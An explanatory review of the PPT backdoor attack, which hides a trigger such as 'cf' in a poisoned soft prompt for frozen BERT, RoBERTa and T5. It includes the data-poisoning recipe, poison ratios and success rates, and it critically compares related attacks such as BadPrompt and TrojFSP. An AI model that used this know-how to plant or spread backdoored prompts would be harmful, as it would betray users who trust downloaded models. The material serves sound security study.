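# PPT: backdoors in pretrained language models through poisoned prompt tuning

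## Background: soft prompts and backdoors

Poisoned Prompt Tuning (PPT) is an attack on pretrained language models, which are trained on large amounts of text before users adapt them to their own tasks. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a soft prompt. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that a user adds before the input without changing the model's weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case a rare string such as "cf". With the poisoned prompt loaded, the model assigns nearly every text containing the trigger to a class the attacker chose. Du and colleagues reported that the attack worked about 99% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy on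 text without the trigger. PPT also stands for Pre-trained Prompt Tuning, an unrelated method from another paper titled *PPT* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2022), which improves prompts trained on few examples.

### How prompt tuning classifies a film review

Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and one review reads "I would highly recommend this". The standard way to adapt a model to such a task is fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights on labelled examples. Prompt-based methods instead use an ability the model already has. BERT and RoBERTa, two of the three models in the PPT experiments, learned in pretraining to fill in words removed from ordinary text, so a user can have them classify the review by filling in a blank.

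A template is a fixed pattern with a place for the review and a place for the blank. In Du and colleagues' example, the model receives "I would highly recommend this. It was [MASK].", where [MASK] marks the word to predict.

The added words "It was" are a hard prompt, meaning real words that somebody chose. A prompt doesn't have to consist of words, though, because a language model first replaces each token (a word or a piece of one) with a list of numbers, its embedding, and every later step works on those lists. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a soft prompt, made of extra vectors of the same length, in front of the text's embeddings and learned their values through training. If a text has $n$ tokens and each embedding has $d$ numbers, the model normally receives an $n \times d$ table. With a soft prompt of $m$ vectors,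 it receives an $(m+n) \times d$ table and processes it as usual. Du and colleagues used 20 such vectors in their main experiments, in front of a template that adds "is [MASK]." to the text.

The vectors start from random values or from the embeddings of real words. The model processes a labelled review with the vectors in front and computes how likely each word is to fill the blank. Gradient descent, a standard procedure that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error, then changes the vectors to make the right word more likely. The model's weights are used in the calculation but never change, so the model is called frozen. Prompt tuning means adapting a frozen model by training only a soft prompt. The trained vectors are not readable as text. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to theirs, they often found the class names they had used as starting values,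 but nothing else they could interpret.

For the blank in the review, the model computes

$$p([\text{MASK}] = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \text{Softmax}(E_w \cdot h)$$

Here $w$ is a candidate word, such as "great", and $x_{\text{prompt}}$ is the complete input, made up of the soft prompt, the review and the template. The vector $h$ is the output of the model's last layer at the position of the blank, and $E_w$ is the embedding of $w$. The score of $w$ is $E_w \cdot h$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising $e \approx 2.718$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total over all candidates. A word that scores 2 points above another is therefore about 7.4 times as likely.

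The soft prompt affects this calculation only through $h$. Changing the prompt vectors at the front of the input changes $h$ at the blank, while the candidate words' embeddings stay fixed.

A table called the verbalizer converts the predicted word into a class. For example, "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative. The words in this table are called label words, and the one with the higher probability determines the class. A class can have several label words, but Du and colleagues mostly used one per class.

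### One stored model, many small files

Fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the whole model for every task. For the largest version of T5, a Google language model, each copy contains 11 billion numbers. Lester and colleagues instead used a soft prompt of five vectors, which contains 20,480. At four bytes per number, that is about 80 kilobytes per task instead of 44 gigabytes. With soft prompts, a single frozen model can stay in memory and handle film reviews, spam and toxic comments, even in the same batch, using a small prompt file for each task.

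The comparison slightly favors prompt tuning, since the main experiments of Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors. Even so, those prompts were more than 20,000 times smaller than the model. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning matched fine-tuning with the 11-billion-parameter T5 model but fell short with smaller ones. The PPT experiments used the "base" versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, which are far smaller than 11 billion parameters.

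Training a good soft prompt is also hard, even though the resulting file is small. In *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, Li, Su and Collier (2025) write that the original method has difficulty converging, depends on the starting values and the learning rate, and needs sufficient training data. People who lack the data or patience for this have good reason to look for a prompt that someone else has already trained.

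Software was making such reuse easier. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2021) released *OpenPrompt*, an open-source toolkit from Tsinghua University that lets users swap the model, template and verbalizer, and choose to freeze the model and train only the prompt. According to Du and colleagues, users could also load prompts trained by third parties. The attacker in their paper exploits this by uploading a poisoned prompt to a public platform.

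### Backdoors before PPT

Backdoors in neural networks predate prompt tuning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied the risks of paying an outside company to train a network or downloading one that a stranger has trained. The attacker poisons the training set by copying some of the images, adding a small mark to each copy, and giving the copies the label the attacker wants. The attacker then trains the network on the originals and copies together.

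In their street-sign experiment, the attacker trained the network to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a mark on it, such as a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The trained network mislabeled about 90% of marked stop signs this way. On unmarked signs, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A user who tests such a network on held-out images sees only the normal accuracy, because none of those images has the mark.

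Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, applied the method to text. (An LSTM is an older kind of network for processing sequences.) Their trigger was a complete sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". They inserted it at random positions in negative film reviews, changed the labels of those reviews to positive, and added them to the training data. Poisoning 1% of the training set was enough for the attack to succeed around 95% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within two percentage points of the clean model's.

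Pretrained language models made backdoors harder to preserve, because users usually fine-tune the weights they download, and fine-tuning can overwrite whatever the attacker put there. BadNets had already shown some of this weakening. After its network was retrained on Swedish road signs, the marks lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, a much milder effect than on the original American signs.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed poisoned weights to survive fine-tuning. While poisoning the model, they added a penalty whenever the poisoning and the expected fine-tuning pushed the weights in opposite directions. Before the poisoning began, they also replaced the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words associated with the target label, the class the attacker wants. For positive film reviews, these would be words like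 "great" and "amazing". They called this replacement embedding surgery. Rare triggers suit this attack because the embedding of a string that almost never occurs in the user's data hardly changes during fine-tuning.

The victim model was BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. With both techniques, inserting a trigger made the model classify 100% of the negative sentences as positive. Its accuracy on clean sentences was 92.3%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. Adding the trigger "cf" to a sentence about a "lifeless movie" raised the model's confidence that it was positive from 0.10% to almost 100%. The attack also worked when the attacker had only IMDb film reviews instead of the user's own data. Plain poisoning had a success rate of only 14.5% with IMDb data but reached 100% with Yelp or Amazon data, so the added techniques were not always necessary.

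PPT takes its trigger, "cf", from this work. Du and colleagues credit the trigger to Kurita and colleagues. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) traces it to BadNets, but the BadNets experiments were on images.

### Two measures of a backdoor

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, which Kurita and colleagues called the "label flip rate", is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label.

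The success rate is measured only on inputs from classes other than the attacker's target. Suppose a test set has 1,000 film reviews, half of them negative, and an attacker wants the model to call them all positive. The tester inserts the trigger "cf" into the 500 negative reviews and counts how many the model now calls positive. If the tester counted all 1,000, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 50%, because half the reviews are positive.

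Even with the right 500 reviews, the success rate usually starts a little above zero because an ordinary model misclassifies some negative reviews. In Kurita and colleagues' experiments, the rate for the unpoisoned BERT was 4.2%. A reported success rate is best compared with a baseline like this, which Du and colleagues give for each of their tasks.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy are only informative together. A broken model that labels every review positive has an attack success rate of 100% but a clean accuracy of 50% on the test set above. Its owner would notice the low accuracy and discard the model, so the attack would be useless. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the same reason for reporting both numbers.

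Researchers still use this pair of measures for much newer systems, adjusting them somewhat for models that write text instead of choosing a class. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of models that write computer commands, measures how often the harmful output appears with and without the trigger, and whether the model remains as capable as an unpoisoned one.

### A poisoned prompt on a clean model

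In Kurita and colleagues' attack, the backdoor is in the model's weights, and the user's own training data can be clean. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a poisoned model also works against users of prompt tuning, in this case for image classifiers, where the prompt is a trained border of pixels around the picture. The attacker distributes a poisoned model, and the user trains a clean prompt for it. The attacker designs the backdoor to stay inactive until the model receives both a trained prompt and the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time with one common network.

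PPT poisons the prompt instead of the model. The attacker never alters BERT, so a user's copy from the usual source matches the original byte for byte. The backdoor exists only while the poisoned prompt is loaded, and deleting that small file removes it. Yang and colleagues see this as a limitation of poisoned prompts, because the attack fails as soon as the victim uses a different one. Someone who trains a soft prompt on trustworthy data is safe from PPT, but is still exposed if the underlying model came from an attacker.

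Du and colleagues described PPT as the first backdoor attack on prompt learning. It restricts the attacker in a way that earlier attacks did not. Kurita and colleagues could change any weight in BERT, including the embedding of the trigger word "cf". An attacker who uses PPT must leave the model's weights unchanged and fit both the honest task and the backdoor into the prompt vectors.

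## How a poisoned prompt is made and why a small one is enough

Du and colleagues describe a scenario in which a malicious service provider trains a soft prompt for a public model such as BERT, hides a backdoor in it and uploads it to a site such as GitHub. A victim downloads the prompt and loads it into a clean copy of the same model. If the victim uses the prompt to filter spam, for example, a spammer who knows the trigger can get a message through by adding the trigger to it.

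The attacker has to know which model the victim will use, since a prompt trained for BERT is of no use in T5. Du and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because most people use a few well-known models. They are less sure about the attacker's data, so they consider three cases:

- **The same dataset.** The attacker has the data for the victim's own task, which is plausible when the task uses a public dataset.
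- **The same domain.** The attacker has similar data, such as IMDb film reviews when the victim classifies the film-review sentences in SST-2.
- **A different domain.** The attacker has only unrelated data, such as film reviews when the victim wants to detect spam.

In their tests the backdoor usually survived a change of dataset, but accuracy on the victim's task often did not.

Some later papers assume a different kind of attacker. In *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a customer uploads a small training set to a company and pays it to train a prompt model, so a dishonest company has the victim's own data from the start.

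### Poisoning the training data

Suppose the task is SST-2 and the attacker wants every triggered sentence to come out as positive. The attacker copies some of the negative sentences, puts "cf" at the beginning of each copy and changes its label to positive. The copies then go into the training set alongside the clean data:

$$D = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}, \qquad |D_{\text{poison}}| = \lambda \cdot |D_{\text{clean}}|$$

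Here $\lambda$ is the poison ratio, which Du and colleagues set to 0.1 by default. Their SST-2 training set has 60,613 sentences, so the attacker adds about 6,061 poisoned ones, or about 9% of the enlarged set. *PoisonPrompt*, a later attack by Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), instead poisons 5% of the existing training examples, so poison ratios from different papers are not always comparable.

Because the originals stay in the training set, each copied sentence appears twice, once as a negative example and once, with "cf" in front, as a positive one. If the prompt makes the model ignore "cf", the model will misclassify one of the two. Training can get both right only by making the prediction depend on the trigger. A rare string works well as the trigger because it almost never appears in ordinary text, so it rarely sets off the backdoor by accident.

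### The training objective

The attacker now trains the prompt on the enlarged set and leaves the model frozen. Du and colleagues write the objective as

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f(x,p,\theta_p),\,y\big) + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poison}}} \big[\, I\big(f(x\oplus\Delta,p,\theta_p)\neq t\big) \big] \Big\}$$

The trainable parameters $\theta_p$ are the entries of the soft prompt $p$. The function $f$ gives the predicted class, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, and $x\oplus\Delta$ is the text $x$ with the trigger $\Delta$ inserted. The first term is the usual prompt-tuning loss $L$, which is large when the model gets clean examples wrong. In the second term, the indicator function $I$ equals 1 if the predicted class differs from the target label $t$ and 0 if it matches. Its average is the share of poisoned examples on which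 the backdoor doesn't work yet.

Gradient descent can't minimise that indicator because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which gives no information about which way to move the prompt vectors. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 30% and "terrible" 70% on a poisoned sentence whose target is "great". If a small change to the prompt raises the probability of "great" to 35%, the predicted class is still negative, so the indicator is still 1.

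Training therefore needs a smooth substitute. The standard one is cross-entropy, which for a poisoned text $x_p$ and target label word $w^t$ is

$$-\log p\big([\text{MASK}] = w^t \mid x_p\big)$$

In the example, the cross-entropy falls from 1.20 to 1.05 as the probability of "great" rises from 30% to 35%, so the gradient points in a useful direction. The indicator is probably shorthand for the goal, because Du and colleagues describe the step as supervised learning on the poisoned dataset, which would normally mean cross-entropy for both clean and poisoned examples.

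Later papers use the same loss in both terms of the training objective. Cai and colleagues use the model's ordinary training loss, although their attack also changes the model's weights. *TrojFSP* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses cross-entropy for a frozen language model, and *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a frozen model that matches images with text.

The printed formula has two smaller oddities. It inserts the trigger into examples that already contain it, and it averages the clean and poisoned examples separately. At a ratio of 0.1, separate averaging would give each poisoned example ten times the weight of a clean one, whereas ordinary training on the combined set weights every example equally. Anyone reproducing PPT would have to choose between the two weightings, and the choice could matter most when there are few poisoned examples.

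### How large the prompt has to be

BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers. The default prompt of 20 vectors therefore has $20 \times 768 = 15{,}360$ trainable numbers, about 0.014% of the model's roughly 110 million. At four bytes each, they take up about 61 kilobytes.

The attack seems to need even less than this. Du and colleagues write that PPT reached a 99% success rate with a single vector, which is 768 numbers for BERT. They mention this in one sentence and don't name the model or report its accuracy on clean inputs, so it's hard to know how the single vector affected the model's normal performance.

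Zheng and colleagues give better evidence that one vector can carry a backdoor. They used a 20-vector prompt with RoBERTa-Large and only 16 training examples per class, and varied how many of the vectors the attack could change. When it changed one, the success rate was 99.3% and clean accuracy was 77.5%, against 78.1% for an unpoisoned prompt. When it changed all 20, the success rate was 100% but clean accuracy fell to 64.2%, which they attribute to overfitting the few training examples. Their attack also improves on PPT in other ways, so these results don't show that a one-vector PPT prompt would do as well.

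So few numbers can be enough partly because the frozen model can already tell "cf" apart from other tokens and can already predict "great". The prompt only has to change how the model's output at the blank depends on the trigger.

A single input vector can also hold a lot of information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector at a time to make a frozen model reproduce a particular text. With Pythia-160M, a small model whose embeddings also have 768 numbers, one vector was enough to reproduce passages of 80 tokens at 99% accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens. The models' knowledge of English doesn't fully explain these results, since one vector could also encode 65 tokens of random words in the small model and 792 in the large one.

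Compared with that, the rule "answer 'great' when you see 'cf'" is very little to store. The comparison is loose, though, because a poisoned prompt has to work on sentences the attacker has never seen, while reproducing a fixed text doesn't require the model to react to new input.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Du and colleagues lowered the poison ratio on SST-2 step by step from 0.1 to 0.001. The attack still worked well at 0.005, which is about 300 poisoned sentences in a training set of 60,000, and clean accuracy remained stable throughout. Below that, the success rate fell quickly. They also tried a longer prompt at the three lowest ratios, with these success rates in percent:

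| Poison ratio (sentences added) | BERT, 20 vectors | BERT, 50 vectors | RoBERTa, 20 vectors | RoBERTa, 50 vectors | T5, 20 vectors | T5, 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (about 61) | 16.9 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 15.7 |
| 0.002 (about 121) | 55.8 | 71.7 | 11.4 | 81.5 | 71.9 | 93.1 |
| 0.003 (about 182) | 86.4 | 86.4 | 21.3 | 69.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 |

At 0.001, the attack basically failed. Its success rates were 11% to 18%, not far above the 7% to 11% baseline with clean prompts.

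Du and colleagues conclude that more vectors make the attack better because they leave more spare room for the backdoor, but the table only partly supports this. The longer prompt did better in six of the nine comparisons, most clearly at 0.002, where the success rate on RoBERTa rose from 11.4% to 81.5%. It made no difference in one comparison and did slightly worse in two. With 50 vectors, the success rate on RoBERTa also fell to 69.6% when the attacker added more poison. Spare room can't easily explain that drop, which looks more like variation between training runs. Du and colleagues report one number per setting and no measure of spread, so the small differences mean little.

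With a single dataset, the poisoning ratio and the number of poisoned examples rise and fall together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that the number mattered much more. In their pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

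Souly and colleagues trained the models' weights, and it's unclear whether their result also holds for soft prompts. If it does, "about 300 examples" summarizes the PPT experiment better than "a ratio of 0.005". The difference is large for small datasets. In RTE, the smallest dataset in the PPT experiments, a ratio of 0.005 would poison only 11 of the 2,240 training examples.

### Other triggers, positions and backdoors

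The choice of trigger hardly mattered. Du and colleagues replaced "cf" with four other rare strings, "bb", "mb", "mn" and "tq", and the success rate on SST-2 stayed above 99% with each. Clean accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 94.3%. The trigger's position didn't matter either, and the attack succeeded every time with the trigger at the beginning of the sentence, at the end or in a random place. Random placement gave the highest clean accuracy, 94.26% against 93.57% at the beginning, a difference of only six of the 872 test sentences.

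PPT also varied the verbalizer. Several label words per class worked about as well as one. A soft verbalizer, in which the label words are also trained vectors, made the attack stronger but lowered accuracy on the legitimate task.

A harder test put five backdoors into the same prompt. It used SST-5, a dataset of film reviews in five classes from very negative to very positive, and gave each class its own trigger. The average success rate was 100% on BERT, 99.8% on RoBERTa and 99.3% on T5, so a prompt of 20 vectors can evidently hold five separate backdoors.

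Putting five backdoors in the prompt cut T5's accuracy on the original task from 55.11% to 41.99%, although Du and colleagues write that it did no damage to accuracy. BERT's accuracy fell only from 49.86% to 49.36%, and RoBERTa lost about two percentage points. T5 had lost no accuracy with four backdoors. The fifth may have exceeded what the prompt could hold, or that training run may have gone badly. Repeated runs would have shown which.

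### The "shortcut" explanation

Du and colleagues explain the attack by saying that the poisoned prompt creates a "shortcut" between the trigger and the target label word. Some of this follows from the results alone. For a negative review $x$, the prompt must make the model score "terrible" above "great", and with "cf" added it must reverse the order:

$$(E_{\text{great}} - E_{\text{terrible}})\cdot h(x) < 0, \qquad (E_{\text{great}} - E_{\text{terrible}})\cdot h(x \oplus \text{cf}) > 0$$

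Since the embeddings $E$ are frozen, the trigger has to change $h$, the model's output at the blank. A success rate near 100% shows that it does so for almost every review, but not how, and Du and colleagues did not look inside the model. Their main argument for a direct link is that the trigger also worked on text from unrelated tasks. This is decent evidence that the effect doesn't depend on what the text is about, but several mechanisms could produce it.

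The prompt may make the model react to any odd string, not specifically to "cf". An easy test would be to take a prompt trained on "cf" and insert "bb" instead. Souly and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own backdoors, using strings similar to the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. Du and colleagues report no such test. They did try other rare strings, but they used each one as the trigger in training, so that experiment doesn't show how the model reacts to strings it wasn't trained on.

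Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on other positions in the text when it processes each one. *All You Need is One* (2025) found that soft prompts in T5-Base attended mostly to one another and only weakly to the input. If the same holds for PPT, the prompt vectors themselves take in little about the trigger, and the backdoor would have to work mainly through the prompt's effect on later positions. However, that study inserted prompts at every layer, while PPT adds them only at the input.

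Zheng and colleagues used a basic attack to train a poisoned prompt on 16 examples per class, with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. The model's attention to the prompt was about the same with and without the trigger. The attack still succeeded 94.1% of the time, though accuracy fell sharply, so the trigger apparently doesn't need to draw extra attention to the prompt for a backdoor to work. Extra attention does seem to help. When they added a term to the objective that rewarded a difference in attention between inputs with and without the trigger, the success rate of their improved attack rose from 93.5% to 99.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 75.1% to 77.5%.

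## What the experiments show, and what they leave out

Du and colleagues tested PPT on eight datasets with two classes each. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, OffensEval and Twitter contain offensive and harmless posts, and Enron and Lingspam contain spam and legitimate email. QNLI and RTE contain pairs of texts. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE whether one text follows from another. For each dataset, they trained a clean prompt and a poisoned prompt for the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, which gives 24 comparisons. They used 20 vectors and a poison ratio of 0.1 throughout.

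### Main results

The trigger almost always worked, with success rates from 99.19% to 100%, and 14 of the 24 rates were exactly 100%. With clean prompts, the rates were at most 10.5% on the six single-text datasets. They were higher on the sentence-pair datasets, where the models make more mistakes even without the attack. On RTE, RoBERTa with a clean prompt already gave the target label to 43.8% of the inputs from the other class, so the attack could raise the rate by less there.

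Accuracy on inputs without the trigger, in percent, changed as follows from the clean prompt to the poisoned one:

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.71 → 90.48 | 93.11 → 92.08 | 93.57 → 93.57 |
| IMDb | 91.26 → 91.40 | 93.90 → 94.01 | 93.82 → 93.52 |
| OffensEval | 83.60 → 84.76 | 83.95 → 84.42 | 79.77 → 79.77 |
| Twitter | 94.31 → 94.35 | 94.29 → 94.29 | 94.04 → 94.22 |
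| Enron | 98.70 → 98.68 | 98.70 → 98.65 | 98.32 → 99.07 |
| Lingspam | 99.83 → 99.83 | 99.83 → 100.00 | 99.83 → 99.48 |
| QNLI | 83.81 → 83.96 | 86.05 → 86.53 | 92.53 → 81.36 |
| RTE | 54.51 → 54.15 | 62.81 → 65.34 | 76.53 → 70.76 |

In 21 of the 24 comparisons, accuracy changed by less than 1.2 points. That is good evidence that a user who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice the backdoor. But BERT's result on RTE adds little to that evidence, because the clean prompt's accuracy was only 54.5%, barely better than guessing, so it could hardly fall.

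Du and colleagues suggest that poisoning sometimes improves accuracy because the poisoned copies act as extra training data. Their example is RoBERTa on Lingspam, where accuracy rose from 99.83% to 100%. The gain is probably one more email classified correctly, but the exact number is unclear. The paper gives the test set as 237 messages, where one mistake would mean 99.58% accuracy, while 99.83% fits one mistake in about 580.

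### The losses on T5

Both large drops are on T5, which lost 11.17 points on QNLI and 5.77 on RTE. Du and colleagues guess that T5 is more fragile on sentence pairs because it generates its answer as text, but they don't test this.

The two drops are not equally solid, because QNLI has 5,463 test questions and RTE has only 277. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays through the luck of which questions are in the test set, is for the QNLI difference about

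$$\sqrt{\frac{0.925 \times 0.075}{5463} + \frac{0.814 \times 0.186}{5463}} \approx 0.0064$$

or 0.64 percentage points. The observed loss is more than 17 times that, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain it. For RTE, the same formula gives 3.7 points. The loss there is 16 questions, or about 1.5 standard errors, and a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in eight.

This calculation treats the two accuracies as independent, although both prompts were tested on the same questions. A stricter test would count the questions on which their answers differed, which Du and colleagues don't report. If there were fewer than 64 such questions in RTE, the RTE loss would exceed two standard errors. The QNLI loss is far larger than chance would explain under either test, but it could still come from one bad training run. Only more runs would show whether poisoning regularly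 causes such a loss in T5.

### Using a prompt on a different dataset

An attacker may not have the victim's data, so Du and colleagues also trained poisoned prompts on one dataset and tested them on another. Each cell gives accuracy, then success rate, in percent:

| Trained on → tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 67.9 / 73.1 | 83.6 / 31.1 | 86.6 / 97.6 |
| Twitter → OffensEval | 82.3 / 99.8 | 80.3 / 100.0 | 82.6 / 100.0 |
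| Enron → Lingspam | 51.5 / 100.0 | 54.0 / 99.2 | 75.7 / 100.0 |
| QNLI → RTE | 51.6 / 95.2 | 54.2 / 89.7 | 53.1 / 100.0 |
| SST-2 → Enron | 60.2 / 95.1 | 70.3 / 98.4 | 62.2 / 100.0 |
| SST-2 → Lingspam | 30.5 / 83.2 | 18.1 / 97.9 | 19.1 / 100.0 |
| SST-2 → OffensEval | 35.7 / 99.5 | 33.9 / 98.1 | 42.9 / 100.0 |
| SST-2 → Twitter | 30.8 / 99.9 | 30.9 / 99.8 | 33.3 / 100.0 |

Prompts transferred best from Twitter to OffensEval. Their accuracy was close to that of prompts trained on OffensEval itself, and the trigger worked essentially every time. Surprisingly, the trigger did worst between the two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, where it succeeded only 31.1% of the time on RoBERTa. One possible reason is that SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDb of whole reviews, in which the trigger "cf" is one token among hundreds.

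On unrelated tasks the pattern is reversed, with success rates of 83% to 100% and accuracy as low as 18.1%. Du and colleagues base their "shortcut" explanation on these results, but they don't report how often the same prompt gives the target label to inputs without the trigger, or how well a clean prompt from the other dataset would do. The prompt may give the target label to nearly every input, with or without the trigger.

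When Cai and colleagues adapted two older attacks to prompts trained on few examples, both reached success rates near 100% on most datasets. But accuracy on the two-class tasks was about 50%, because the models gave every input the target label.

The Lingspam figures look much the same. In the public Lingspam corpus, 481 of 2,893 messages are spam, or 16.6%. Suppose that the target label stands for spam and that "cf" has no effect at all. The prompt makes BERT call every spam message spam, and also 83.2% of the legitimate ones, with or without the trigger. The measured success rate would then be 83.2%, exactly as reported. Accuracy would be

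$$0.166 + 0.834 \times (1 - 0.832) \approx 0.306$$

which is 30.6%, against a reported 30.5%. For RoBERTa the same calculation gives 18.4%, against a reported 18.1%. For T5 it gives 16.6% against 19.1%, which leaves room for the trigger to have had a small effect.

This isn't proof, because Du and colleagues don't state which class was the target. If it was legitimate email, the model with the poisoned prompt may have labeled nearly every email as spam unless "cf" appeared, and the backdoor would have worked. The close match on BERT would then be a coincidence. Measuring the success rate without the trigger would settle the question. Until someone does, the tests on unrelated tasks only weakly support a direct link between the trigger and the target word, and the Twitter-to-OffensEval result is better evidence that a backdoor can survive a change of data.

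### What the original paper did not measure

Du and colleagues tested no defences. They also didn't compare PPT with any other attack in their experiments, although they write that poisoning a prompt is "much more concealed and effective" than tuning all of a model's weights. The earlier attack by Kurita and colleagues on BERT's weights also reached 100% attack success on SST-2, with 92.3% accuracy to PPT's 90.5%. The setups differ, but these results don't show that PPT is more effective.

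All three models were small even for 2022, and every task was a classification task. So the experiments don't show whether a poisoned prompt could make a model write specific harmful text, which matters more for chatbots and agents than a wrong label does.

The paper also reports no repeated runs, though results can vary between them. When Cai and colleagues trained each attack on five samples of the data, a simple rare-word attack on SST-2 had an average accuracy of 73.8% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Their training sets had only 32 sentences, so results with 60,000 should vary less, but we can't tell how much less from a single run.

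### BadPrompt, the other attack from 2022

Cai and colleagues' own attack, BadPrompt, was designed for such small training sets. Its triggers are short combinations of words taken from training examples of the target class, rather than a fixed string like "cf". It keeps the combinations that most strongly lead a clean model to predict that class and discards those that resemble examples of other classes. It then learns to pick the best of 20 candidates for each input. On SST-2, with RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class, BadPrompt had a success rate of 97.1% and an accuracy of 92.0%, compared with 93.5% accuracy for a clean model.

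Later papers disagree about whether BadPrompt is the same kind of attack as PPT. *LMSanitator* (2023), a paper on defending prompt tuning, describes both as attacks that put backdoors into soft prompts. Zheng and colleagues object that BadPrompt also changes the language model's weights. In the BadPrompt paper, Cai and colleagues write that they target prompt learning "instead of attacking PLMs" (pretrained language models), which fits *LMSanitator*'s description. However, their training objective includes the language model's weights among the parameters to be trained, as Zheng and colleagues' objection implies.

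The objective is the better guide, since it defines what the training changes. Cai and colleagues evidently use "clean model" to mean the unpoisoned model the attacker starts with, which training then poisons. On this reading, the victim receives a whole altered model instead of a small file to load into a trusted copy. This difference also makes BadPrompt's results a poor basis for judging PPT. Training the whole model on 32 sentences gave over 90% clean accuracy on SST-2, while Zheng and colleagues got only 78.1% when they trained a clean soft prompt for a frozen RoBERTa-large on the same number of sentences.

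### PPT with 16 examples per class

Zheng and colleagues retested PPT under these harder conditions, with RoBERTa-large frozen. On SST-2, the attack succeeded on 90.1% of triggered inputs, and the poisoned prompt lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, to 70.5%. Du and colleagues had used 60,613 training sentences for the same task.

Part of the problem is that poisoning unbalances the classes. If there are two classes of 16 examples each, adding eight poisoned copies increases the target class to 24. The prompt then favours the target label even without a trigger. The imbalance was much milder in the original SST-2 experiment, where the number of poisoned copies was only a tenth of the number of clean examples. Using fewer copies doesn't solve the problem, because there are already so few. When Zheng and colleagues poisoned only 10% of the examples, the attack's success rate fell to 35.4%.

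Overfitting adds to the damage. Twenty vectors for RoBERTa-large contain 20,480 numbers, which is a lot to fit to 32 sentences. Zheng and colleagues found that test loss was 50% to 85% higher than training loss.

Their own attack, TrojFSP, makes three changes. To restore the balance, it reduces the weight of clean examples from the target class. If $\alpha$ is the share of other-class examples that the attacker poisons and $n$ is the number of classes, the weight $\beta$ satisfies

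$$\beta + \alpha(n-1) = 1$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight is 0.5, so the 16 clean examples of the target class count as eight. The eight poisoned copies bring the total back to 16.

To limit overfitting, TrojFSP poisons only the vector that matters least, which it finds by measuring how much scaling each vector changes the loss on clean data. The last change is the attention term described earlier. With all three changes, the success rate on SST-2 rose to 99.3% and accuracy to 77.5%, within a point of the clean prompt. On MR, another set of film reviews, TrojFSP reached a success rate of 97.3% and an accuracy of 75.5%, against 76.2% for a clean prompt. On the five-class SST-5, its success rate was 98.3% and its accuracy 32.6%, against 33.1% for a clean prompt.

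Zheng and colleagues don't state whether PPT used its usual trigger, "cf", in the retest or TrojFSP's trigger, which is an unusual sentence structure, as in "Generally quite funny, this gender-bending comedy is". A sentence structure is probably harder to learn from a handful of examples than a rare string. If PPT had to use TrojFSP's trigger, some of the 90.1% reflects the trigger and not the training method.

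### Later reruns on larger models

A comparison table in a later paper repeats Du and colleagues' PPT results for RoBERTa-base but labels the model "RoBERTa-large". The figures, 92.08% accuracy and a 100% success rate with 60,613 training examples, are therefore not evidence about the larger model.

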